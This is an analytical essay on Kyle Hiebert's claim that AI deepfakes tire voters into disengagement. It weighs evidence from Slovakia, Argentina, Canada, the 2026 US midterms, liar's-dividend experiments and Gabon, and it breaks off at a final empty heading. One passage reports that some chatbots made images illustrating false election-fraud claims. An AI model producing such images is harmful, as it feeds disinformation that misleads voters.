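# Kyle Hiebert on deepfakes, the liar's dividend and election integrity

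## Kyle Hiebert's argument about deepfakes and democracy

Kyle Hiebert is a political risk analyst who writes about emerging technologies and the states that compete over them. In early 2024, with national elections due in many countries, he argued that AI-generated fakes would damage democracy by exhausting voters as well as fooling them. He thought voters tired of sorting true from false would stop paying attention to politics, and that movements hostile to democracy would benefit from their disengagement.

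TechTarget's profile, *Kyle Hiebert*, describes Hiebert as an independent researcher and a contributing writer for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. He was deputy editor of the Africa Conflict Monitor, based in Cape Town and Johannesburg, and is a consultant to the African Futures programme of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. The magazine OpenCanada, where he appears as Kyle Volpi Hiebert, places him in Montreal. He analyses what could go wrong and who would gain from it, rather than measuring how voters behave, and his argument reflects this.

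### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a request. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the technique behind such software, with "fake". In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, excludes AI-written text from the definition because deepfakes work by realistic impersonation. CIVICUS also distinguishes deepfakes from cheapfakes, which need no AI and can be made by cropping a photograph, slowing down a clip or putting a false caption on a real photograph or clip.

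Disinformation is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive. It becomes misinformation when people pass it on without knowing of that intent, so the same clip can be disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation when a viewer forwards it. Disinformation, misinformation and deepfakes can overlap, but none of these categories contains another. Most disinformation in history involved no AI, and a deepfake that everyone recognises as a joke deceives nobody.

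Deepfake technology predates the worry about its effect on elections. CIVICUS traces it to experiments with computer-generated imagery in the 1990s and then to 2014, when the researcher Ian Goodfellow introduced generative adversarial networks. In these, one program produces images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. For some years, making such images still required coding skill and special hardware, until consumer products such as ChatGPT and Gemini removed most of the difficulty.

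### Why 2024 drew such warnings

Those products reached the public shortly before an unusually large number of elections. *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries influence U.S. elections* (Tuquero, 2023), written for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact, collected expert warnings that the new tools made fake political messages, profile photos, video and audio cheaper to produce and harder for both people and machines to detect. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that experts agreed 2024 would be the year of AI-driven deepfakes, with possibly disastrous results for democracies already at risk. Analysts at the Munich Security Conference thought policy-makers were "rightly alarmed" but also asked how much of the alarm was hype. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) recalls that observers around the world were bracing for the impact.

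Participants in a workshop whose report the Government of Canada published in 2023 took a calmer view. They treated deepfakes as a modern evolution of disinformation, a problem that security services already knew. Hiebert is closer to those who raised the alarm, but his concern is more specific than most of their warnings.

### From autonomous weapons to voters

Hiebert's earlier work helps explain how he came to this argument. Hiebert (2022) wrote an essay for CIGI on lethal autonomous weapons, machines that select and kill a target without a human decision. United Nations talks on restricting them had just failed again, after eight years. He concluded that "technological progress is far outpacing deliberations over containment", citing military drones as a precedent. In the 2000s drones were expensive, hard to operate and almost exclusively American. Less than two decades later they were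 cheap, several countries exported them, and by some estimates more than 100 states had active programmes, but there were still no international rules. He expected insurgents and despots to get hold of autonomous weapons too.

He did not think a ban would work, because the great powers had too much to gain from building the machines and because "governments are badly struggling with how to regulate AI". He instead favored agreed norms, such as a non-binding code of conduct, though he admitted that these were imperfect. In another essay, *The Splinternet Has Arrived*, Hiebert warned that the division of the internet into rival digital blocs could worsen problems that countries have to solve together.

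Hiebert (2024) makes the argument about voters in *Generative AI Risks Further Atomizing Democratic Societies*, another CIGI article. PYMNTS, a business news site, published a condensed retelling on 4 March 2024. The retelling is not in Hiebert's words, so its hedges and confident adverbs are poor evidence of how sure he was. "Atomizing" means breaking a society up into individuals with little to hold them together, and the retelling likewise refers to eroding social cohesion in the West.

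Hiebert's 2024 argument keeps part of his 2022 essay's reasoning, in which a technology gets cheap and spreads to people who will abuse it while public authorities lag behind. The 2022 essay concerns the physical harm that armies, armed groups and regimes could do with autonomous weapons. In 2024 the damage is to citizens' willingness to take part in public life, and citizens cause some of it themselves. Hiebert noted in 2022 that an unpopular leader may find a foreign war a useful distraction from troubles at home, whereas in 2024 he describes voters choosing their own distractions on their phones.

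In 2022, Hiebert had also fairly presented the case for autonomous weapons, including the claim that they could spare civilians. The retelling of his argument includes no comparable case for generative AI in politics, though he may have made one in the full version.

### The argument step by step

As PYMNTS retells it, the argument comes to this:

1. Generative AI makes convincing fakes cheap and plentiful.
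2. Political campaigns and hostile actors use them.
3. Voters cannot reliably sort the true from the false.
4. A growing number of voters therefore give up on politics and retreat into entertainment, much of it AI-made.
5. Anti-democratic movements gain from the retreat.

By early 2024 it was safe to say that fakes had become cheap to make. *AI disinformation could threaten Africa's elections* (Gerhäusser and Schwikowski, 2025) opens by quoting a speaker who says that anyone can now produce disinformation at home for free. The claim that fakes will also be plentiful enough to swamp everything else is a forecast. For this Hiebert relies on Nina Schick, author of *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, who predicted that as much as 90 percent of online content could be artificially generated by 2025. That figure is the wrong measure for his argument because it covers all content, including advertising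 and filler, and counts what people and machines publish, whereas a voter's confusion depends on what she sees. Even if nine-tenths of online content were synthetic, she might still see very few fake politicians.

The claim that campaigns use these tools has the best support of the five. Hiebert opens with two elections from late 2023. In Slovakia, a fabricated recording of the progressive politician Michal Šimečka circulated days before he lost. In Argentina, both leading camps used generative AI to flatter their own candidate and smear the other. GIJN adds early cases from Pakistan, Bangladesh and the United States. These cases show that campaigns use the tools, but not that the tools affect results, since a defeat that follows a fake may have had other causes, and some of the Argentine images, such as one of a candidate as a lion, were plainly fantasy.

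The retelling includes no evidence for its claim that voters cannot tell real content from fake. GIJN cites research in which about half of the public could not distinguish real from AI-generated imagery, but the fourth step of Hiebert's argument, in which voters withdraw, requires people to be aware of the problem and find it hopeless. Voters who cannot spot a fake and do not know it will believe it, and will perhaps turn up to vote more angrily than before. A test of detection skill does not measure whether people feel unable to identify fakes.

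Hiebert's concern is with voters who keep their views but stay at home, so the usual objection to alarm about deepfakes only partly answers him. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) give several reasons for thinking that AI content changes few votes: it is hard to persuade people in large numbers, it is hard to reach the right audience, and AI-driven microtargeting (fitting messages to narrow groups of voters) has limited effect. These reasons concern voters who believe a fake and change sides, so they mostly don't apply to Hiebert's argument. But Simon and Altay also hold that socioeconomic, cultural and personal factors shape how people vote more than AI content does. This point does apply, since it would be odd if those factors affected which candidate people choose but not whether they vote.

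Hiebert's forecast of withdrawal has two parts, and the retelling offers no support for either beyond plausibility. The first is that people who are tired of doubtful information will drop politics. The second is that they will turn to the instant, endless amusement that generative AI can supply, without much caring whether it is authentic. In *After the Eighth Great Power*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Lisa Klaassen recalls a similar idea from the media critic Neil Postman. He thought Aldous Huxley had foreseen the future better than George Orwell, with a flood of trivial entertainment lulling people into passivity and no censor needing to ban a book. Postman was writing decades before generative AI, so his view gives Hiebert's forecast a precedent but also raises a difficulty. If television was already enough to pacify the public, somebody has to show what AI adds.

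Voter withdrawal, in Hiebert's sense, means giving up on following politics or voting because one cannot tell what is true. A confused voter might instead rely on one newspaper she trusts or on her party, or she might ignore video and ask her neighbours. Each of these responses would change democratic politics, some for the worse.

Hiebert's mechanism also differs from a more direct one, in which people don't vote because they believe a single deceptive message. CIVICUS lists "voter suppression disinformation" among the main electoral tactics. It consists of false claims about polling dates, eligibility or safety, which aim to keep particular groups at home. The fake clip in Pakistan that GIJN describes called for a boycott, and the fake recording of President Joe Biden told people not to vote in a state primary. Hiebert's argument also does not cover women who leave politics because they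 are attacked with deepfakes. The Munich analysts put non-consensual sexual images and videos of women at an estimated 90 percent of all deepfakes, and they report that disinformation actors increasingly use them to push women out of political and public life. Doubt about what is true has little to do with why these women leave.

### Bannon's strategy and the question of who gains

Hiebert cites Steve Bannon to link tired voters to stronger anti-democratic movements. Bannon, who once ran the right-wing website Breitbart News and helped bring Donald Trump to power, described a strategy in 2018 of manipulating the information environment to influence elections. Hiebert considers this strategy typical of authoritarian populist movements around the world. Klaassen quotes Bannon's phrase for it, "flood the zone with shit".

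The method works because making a claim takes a minute and checking it may take days. A source that publishes enough claims will always be ahead of the people who check them, and no single claim has to convince anybody. Klaassen describes the aim as "less to persuade than to paralyse", with the noise growing until people find it exhausting to hold on to any conviction. On this account, the public exhaustion in Hiebert's fourth step is the strategist's goal rather than an unlucky side effect.

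So Bannon supplies a motive, but a strategist's account of his own plan is not evidence that it works. ChatGPT also did not exist in 2018, and Bannon evidently thought that people could do the flooding with ordinary tools. Generative AI would then make an existing strategy cheaper, not make it possible. That weaker claim is probably enough for Hiebert, and others share it. The Institute for Security Studies (2026) finds in *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* that generative AI can spread deepfakes more cheaply, faster and on a vastly larger scale than troll farms, which are offices of paid staff who post under false names.

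Voter withdrawal helps anti-democratic candidates only if their opponents' supporters withdraw at a higher rate. Suppose that 52 voters in a hundred prefer a democratic candidate and 48 prefer an authoritarian one. If a tenth of each group stays at home, the democrat still wins, by 46.8 to 43.2. If only the democrat's supporters lose a tenth, the authoritarian wins by 48 to 46.8. Hiebert's argument therefore depends on moderate or democratic voters giving up sooner than the followers of populist movements. That may well happen, since committed followers have a leader to tell them what to believe, but the retelling contains no argument for it.

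Hiebert's argument could rest on a weaker claim that doesn't depend on who stays at home on polling day. Movements of this kind might benefit from a tired public between elections, when fewer people are watching what a government does. Doubt also helps a politician caught on a genuine recording, because he can call it fake. The law professor Danielle Citron, interviewed in the University of Virginia's *With Zelenskyy Surrender Hoax, the Feared Future of Deepfakes Is Here*, calls this the "liar's dividend".

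The institute's 2026 article describes a different way for autocrats to gain from synthetic media. Its main example is Burkina Faso, where fabricated clips present the military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, as a hero with a worldwide following. The flood of clips serves partly to drown out scrutiny, much as in Bannon's plan, but it also inflates Traoré's popularity, which requires people to believe what they see. This challenges Hiebert's 2024 argument, in which the danger lies in citizens who no longer believe anything. Hiebert advises the programme that published the article, but the article is the institute's and does not show whether his own view has changed.

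## Fabricated recordings and the 2024 elections

People who make political fakes generally want to smear an opponent, flatter a candidate or ruler, or invent evidence that an election is rigged. A smear works only if viewers think worse of its target, but flattery can work even on people who know the picture is artificial. Invented evidence of fraud comes closest to the harm Hiebert has in mind, because voters who think the count is fixed have a reason to stay at home whichever candidate they prefer. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) also lists dissenting and "impostering" among the uses of generative AI in 2024.

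### The Slovak recording

Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, was competing with Robert Fico, a former prime minister, in Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. The retelling of Hiebert's article wrongly calls him a contender for the presidency. On 28 September, two days before the vote, a video began to circulate that showed a still image of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, a well-known investigative journalist, over a subtitled soundtrack. For a little over two minutes, imitations of their voices discussed plans to rig the election. As The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) recounts, they talked of buying Romani votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists. The clip both smeared Šimečka and fabricated evidence of fraud. Fortune (2024) also lists fake audio of him discussing a rise in the price of beer, which smeared him without suggesting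 fraud.

Slovak law forbids campaigning in the 48 hours before an election. Because of this rule, the police could warn only of AI fakes in general, without identifying the recording. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reconstructed the day in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. Someone created the file after ten in the morning. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from an anonymous account. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put it on Facebook at about three. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work 45 minutes later and published a detailed correction shortly before ten that night, about seven hours after Marček's post.

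AFP's fact-checker counted more than 100,000 views of the clip on Facebook and another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Even if each Facebook view came from a different person, fewer than 3 percent of Slovakia's about 3.5 million Facebook users saw it there. The clip also spread through chain emails and closed groups, where nobody could count the views.

The Dial states in its subtitle that the fake "swung" the election, but concedes in the article that there is no definitive way to gauge the fake's influence. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi argues that the fake played a key role by galvanising disenchanted voters, but admits that the analysis is speculative. If Afifi is right, the case is awkward for Hiebert, because the fake would have brought tired citizens to the polls.

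Much of the speculation began with exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, so the polls understated his support. The gap between exit poll and result also cannot measure the fake's effect, because exit pollsters question people who have just voted, and anyone the fake had converted would have reported their new choice.

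De Nadal and Jančárik look to earlier causes to explain Fico's victory. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, many Slovaks felt an old cultural tie to Russia, and sympathy for Ukraine had declined as energy supplies and refugees became political issues. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Fico's party had campaigned on the danger of a rigged vote. The fake recording therefore matched what many people already suspected, and it is hard to say what difference it made.

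None of this shows that the recording was harmless, and de Nadal and Jančárik do not claim that it was. They point out that politicians shared it as though it were genuine, which gave it an authority that an anonymous account could not.

### Flattery in Argentina and Burkina Faso

In Argentina's 2023 presidential campaign, both camps used generative AI openly. According to a retelling of Hiebert's article, the libertarian Javier Milei appeared as a lion protecting the nation. Supporters of his opponent, Sergio Massa, depicted Massa as the hero of Hollywood films and Milei as the villain. Simon and Altay cite campaign reporting that found the AI material was either labeled or too obviously artificial to fool anybody, so it was unlikely to leave voters unsure what was true. They compare such images to political cartoons and posters, which have always flattered and mocked without much regard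 for accuracy.

Massa's campaign also posted a fabricated video on Instagram, which it later removed, showing Milei arguing for a legal market in human organs. The video smeared a real person with invented speech, and it is the only Argentine example in the retelling that resembles the Slovak one. It may have lost Milei votes, but he won the election, so Argentina is a poor example of a deepfake deciding a result.

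*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests why so much of this material is open or flattering. Influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote rather than attack, because they want to limit their legal and reputational risks. If so, deception is limited partly by the makers' own caution, which could weaken if nobody punished them. This would also explain why the worst fakes tend to come from sources with no reputation to protect, such as the anonymous account in Slovakia.

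The clips that glorify Ibrahim Traoré in Burkina Faso are also flattering, but they are less innocent because they build a following for a military ruler who does not depend on votes. Indonesia had a gentler version in 2024, when AI-generated cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

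Hiebert's two examples predate 2024, the year he was worried about. The widest count for that year is *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. The panel looked at all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and found 215 incidents of generative AI use, with at least one in four-fifths of those countries.

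CIVICUS mistakenly presents the 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. IPIE recorded every political use of generative AI that it found in reports from the world's media, including voter targeting and attempts to inform the public. It classed 69 percent of the incidents as harmful based on how the reports portrayed them, not on a measured effect on voters. Of all the incidents, 46 percent had no known source, candidates and parties produced a quarter, and foreign actors produced a fifth.

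In a smaller study, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of deceptive political communication.

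Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. AI was still cheaper. The man who made the fake Biden robocall said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost one dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. But a few hundred dollars would not have stopped a serious campaign, and cheapfakes remained the usual choice. They outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in one collection of election misinformation in the United States, and by more than twenty to one in Bangladesh.

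Both counts depend on somebody noticing an incident and reporting it, so they would miss a fake that fooled everybody. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may be missing many entries, though they note that a similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund had only 133. The *AI Democracy Initiative*, a project of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), adds that political actors often have little reason to disclose their use of AI.

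### Reasons to expect small effects

Counts of incidents are weak evidence of influence, and the argument that the influence was small rests mostly on older research into persuasion. Simon and Altay first argue that generative AI makes false clips easier to produce but doesn't give people more time to watch them. During an election, a clip competes for attention with every other message and with entertainment. The people who do watch it have often sought out that kind of content. They could already find plenty of falsehoods online, so a larger supply won't necessarily lead them to consume more.

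A more realistic fake is not necessarily more persuasive, because people judge a recording partly by who passes it on. Simon and Altay suggest that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an unknown account.

Changing votes is also difficult. Kalla and Broockman, whom Simon and Altay cite, pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Another experiment exposed about 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The effects on turnout were small and differed between groups of voters. Hiebert's argument depends on such a difference, and the experiment suggests that political messages can produce one, but on a much smaller scale than commentators tend to assume. However,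 it tested ordinary advertising, not years of exposure to material that nobody trusts.

The evidence from 2024 fits these expectations. Researchers who examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by PolitiFact, said AI had not driven two of the main American falsehoods of that autumn, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about federal hurricane relief.

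De Nadal and Jančárik are sceptical of arguments that play down misinformation because it reaches few people, since propaganda increasingly moves through encrypted messaging apps, where researchers cannot see it. They add that studies of how much misinformation people consume often cover only a few countries, and that consumption is probably higher where trust in the news is as low as in Slovakia. The Indian study partly answers the first objection because it looked at WhatsApp. But it covers only one country, and its focus on viral messages means it would miss a fake aimed at a few hundred people in a marginal district.

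Small effects are also very hard to detect. A typical opinion poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it couldn't reliably detect a fake that moved one voter in a hundred, even though that could decide a close race. Simon and Altay concede something like this when they say that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but leaves room for subtler ones. Slovakia weakens their claim that mass persuasion would have shown up in polling discrepancies, because it had such a discrepancy and the cause was probably the pollsters' sample.

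*Brave New Ballot*, by IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, warns against treating the early data as a reason to relax. A later case shows why the point about trusted sources may not always hold. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. These were written articles, not deepfakes, but some legitimate outlets published them, which gave the stories those outlets' credibility.

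### Canada's 2025 election and the 90 percent forecast

Researchers can get around the gaps in press reports by collecting posts directly and testing every image. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, did this for X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April 2025, the week of the federal vote. Their software flagged 5.9 percent of 187,778 image posts as deepfakes, and the rate was highest on X, at 7.9 percent. They count any AI-generated image as a deepfake, whether or not it shows a real person, and many of the flagged items were logo edits or jokes.

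In a test on images that people had checked by hand, the software caught 77.9 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the real pictures. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of fakes was about 6.6 percent, and roughly one flagged image in eight was real.

The flagged images drew only 0.5 percent of all views on X, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1 percent. Most of the accounts that posted them heavily had few followers. Fabrications realistic enough to pass for news photographs were rarer but attracted more views than most other political fakes. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few credible fabrications rather than from the volume of fakes. This is nearly the opposite of Hiebert's view, in which sheer volume wears people out. However, the study did not cover video, audio or private messages, and the first two exclusions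 would have ruled out the Slovak fake.

Nina Schick forecast that up to 90 percent of online content would be synthetic by 2025, but the nearest available measurement is far lower. The Star's *Artificial Internet* (2026) reports a study by researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive, who estimated that about 35 percent of websites newly published between August 2022 and May 2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. That figure includes pages on which a person did much of the work, and it leaves out older websites, most of which predate these tools. The forecast was therefore much too high for text on websites, but the study doesn't cover video or social media posts, so it can't show whether the forecast was wrong for online content as a whole.

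### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns began using AI-generated material in earnest in 2026, two years after the election it was supposed to transform. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, against $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports these figures and the project's warning that they are almost certainly too low. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has its own reasons to dwell on disorder in American elections, but its examples are specific. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of the material carried no notice that AI had made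 it.

The makers of these smears paid to show them to voters. That weakens one part of Simon and Altay's case, since an advertiser who buys an audience does not need a clip to spread by itself. Their argument about persuasion is unaffected, and the first assessments after the vote support it. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports for the American broadcaster NPR that James Talarico, a Democrat, was among the year's most deepfaked candidates. He won his Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their ads. A single win is weak evidence, because Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still list the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

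Fake evidence of fraud has become easier to produce. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that the chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories in conversation, but that some would still make pictures to illustrate false claims about the election.

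## The liar's dividend and voters who stop believing anything

Even fakes that persuade hardly anybody can make genuine recordings easier to dismiss. The law professors Chesney and Citron described this problem in *Deep Fakes* (2019), several years before consumer AI products made fakes easy to produce. Most of the harms they survey arise when a fake convinces people of something that didn't happen. With the liar's dividend, a politician instead calls a genuine recording a deepfake, and people who know about deepfakes are more inclined to believe him. The dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. They also describe a riskier trick, in which the accused produces doctored footage that seems to contradict the accusation. They expect this to work best where the media take no interest and nobody involved has the skill to expose it.

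The fake Slovak recording of Michal Šimečka deceived voters who believed it was real. A politician can also deceive voters without any deepfake, by persuading them that a genuine recording is fake. General cynicism is different and does little to help that politician, because someone who thinks that all politicians lie and that any clip may be fake has no reason to take his word over the recording.

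The liar needs people to doubt selectively. Robert Gehl, a media scholar at York University in Canada, expects them to. "You're going to disbelieve what you don't like," he writes in *Political deepfakes will spread confusion and misinformation* (2023). Gizmodo's *8 Times 'Deepfake' Videos Were Actually Real* (2023) gives the example of a video in which Donald Trump condemned the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. Some of his supporters refused to believe it was him, pointing to his hair colour and head movements.

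The retelling of Hiebert's 2024 article mentions neither the liar's dividend nor the tactic, though his full article may. His premise that voters cannot sort true from false describes the confusion a liar needs. But he expects confused voters to lose interest, whereas the liar needs people who care enough about a scandal to want an excuse for it. Chesney and Citron agree with Hiebert about who gains. They argue that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, the people whose opinions are most prominent gain power, which favours authoritarian leaders. That reasoning would support the last step of Hiebert's argument without assuming which voters stay at home.

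### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how suspicion weakens a genuine clip. Suppose a voter thinks a rumoured scandal is 30 percent likely to be true. If it is true, she thinks there is an even chance that a damning clip will surface. If it is false, a clip can surface only because somebody faked one, and she has some idea, *f*, of how likely that is. Then a clip appears. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her new belief in the scandal:

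(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × *f*)

Of a thousand such rumours, the 300 true ones would produce 150 genuine clips, and the 700 false ones would produce a number of fakes that depends on *f*.

| Believed chance of a clip if the scandal is false | Genuine clips | Fake clips | Belief after seeing a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 7 | 96% |
| 10% | 150 | 70 | 68% |
| 30% | 150 | 210 | 42% |
| 50% | 150 | 350 | 30% |

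In the last row, the clip doesn't change what she believes. The clip is the same in every row, and only her estimate of how common fakes are differs. That estimate may be far from the real figure.

Innocent politicians and most guilty ones deny scandals, so a denial alone should barely change what she believes. A politician who adds that anybody can fake a video these days is trying to raise *f*. But journalists, officials and Hiebert himself may also raise it by warning about deepfakes. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay cite an eight-country survey in which 84 percent of respondents were worried about fakes made with AI. It would be surprising if people that worried put *f* at 1 percent, although worry is not itself an estimate of *f*.

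The same arithmetic can produce Gehl's pattern even when voters reason in good faith. Suppose two voters agree that *f* is 10 percent. One supports the politician and starts with a 5 percent belief in the scandal, which the clip raises only to 21 percent. The other dislikes him and goes from 80 percent to 95. The supporter still thinks the clip is probably fake, and that conclusion follows correctly from her starting belief.

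### Experiments on false claims of fakery

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran the first experiments on whether the tactic works. In five surveys between February 2021 and November 2022, they told 15,287 American adults about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Most participants read a report of the remarks, but 3,467 people in two of the surveys watched a video instead. The researchers then varied the response they attributed to the politician, which in the main comparison was either silence or a false claim that the evidence was misinformation. Some of these claims stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others accused political opponents of a smear.

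The lie increased support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. Pooled across four surveys, the increase was 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty and 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect. In the first survey, 44 percent of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32 and 34 percent of those who saw a false claim.

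The lie mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent, so the gain seems to fit the prediction that liars benefit as the public learns about deepfakes. But the appeal to uncertainty, which should have gained most from this awareness, still failed in the same survey. Schiff and colleagues suggest that strong party feeling just after an election, or differences between participants, may explain the result. They also note that their wording may have weakened the lie against video, because the politician had to allege that somebody had built a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than saying that a written story is untrue.

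The best evidence for this theory about deepfakes therefore comes from cases that did not involve them. It is also unclear how much a false claim of misinformation adds to an ordinary denial. In a survey that compared different replies, claiming misinformation outperformed an apology by 0.10 standard deviations but a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the dividend may be the benefit politicians already gained from denying scandals before deepfakes existed. Plain denials may also work better now than they used to because people have fakes in mind, but the experiment could not separate these explanations.

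Blaming opponents raised support for the politician even among supporters of the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 within the politician's own party. Some participants may have warmed to the politician without changing their minds about the facts. When one survey asked directly whether the politician had really made the remark, 44 percent believed it when the politician stayed silent and about 36 percent after a false claim. Three other surveys, with vaguer questions, found no significant change in belief.

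These gains may be larger than a politician would get in practice, because participants read the reply immediately after the scandal. In one survey, a fact-check that rejected the false claim also eliminated its benefit, though that benefit was already small. But a politician still in office, with friendly media to repeat the claim, might gain more than a retired one.

A newer experiment found a clear effect with video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine that a social media post had accused the speaker of being drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the first politician scored 4.39 after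 the false claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the second scored 4.07 and 3.01.

This does not overturn the earlier result, because Grohmann and colleagues had no version in which the politician stayed silent. Apologizing for being drunk at work means admitting it, so the gap may owe as much to the harm done by confessing as to the benefit of lying. Doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. People who had watched the first politician and read the apology were, on average, unsure whether somebody had manipulated the footage, even though the politician had apparently just admitted it was real. Their average answer was 4.09, where 4 meant undecided. The researchers had given everyone a definition of deepfakes just before asking, which may have made them suspect manipulation.

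### Gabon's president and Harris's crowd

The best-known real-world case is a poor fit for the liar's dividend. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and in December his vice-president announced that he had suffered a stroke. The government then released a video of his New Year's address. He looked stiff, and according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), he blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against him in two elections, called the video a deepfake. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, thought something looked wrong but could not say what. The detection company Deeptrace Labs thought the video was not a deepfake but was not certain. A week after the video's release, soldiers attempted a coup, citing how strange it looked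 as proof that something was wrong with the president.

Later forensic analysis found no manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* gives poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery as the likely reasons for Bongo's appearance.

Bongo's opponents raised the doubt about the video, perhaps sincerely, and nobody was trying to escape blame for something on tape. The opponents also had grounds for suspicion that had little to do with AI. *Gabon*, by Internet Without Borders, the digital rights group that first drew Mother Jones' attention to the video, reports that the authorities censored Gabonese news sites that questioned the president's health. The government also had a motive to deceive, since the constitution required an election within 60 days if the president was unfit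 to rule. A genuine recording of a visibly ill man served the soldiers' purpose as well as a fake would have. The activist Marc Ona Essangui believed that the video really showed Bongo and that the government was hiding how ill he was.

The doubt did not make people passive either. For the radio programme Radiolab, Adler (2019) followed a group of Bongo's opponents who hounded him from abroad with tweets, videos and the uncertainty these created. Hiebert's argument hardly accounts for citizens like them, whose doubt about what they saw made them more active.

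Trump's claim about a photograph of Kamala Harris's supporters is closer to the original idea. In August 2024 he wrote on Truth Social that her campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at an airport rally near Detroit, and that nobody had been there. Thousands of people had attended, and news organisations had filmed them. The photograph showed no misconduct for Trump to deny, but it was real evidence of a rival's popularity, and he stood to gain if his supporters dismissed it. He also accused his opponent of cheating, much as the politicians did in the more successful version of the lie that Schiff and colleagues tested. It is not known whether the claim won him any votes.

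Anyone could check Trump's claim because many unconnected people had recorded the same scene. In the earlier example, a voter thinks a scandal is 30 percent likely and puts *f* at 10 percent. One clip raises her belief to 68 percent, but two clips from independent sources raise it to 91 percent, because two unconnected forgers would have had to invent the same event. The Gabonese had only one video, and it came from the government they suspected.

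### From doubt to withdrawal

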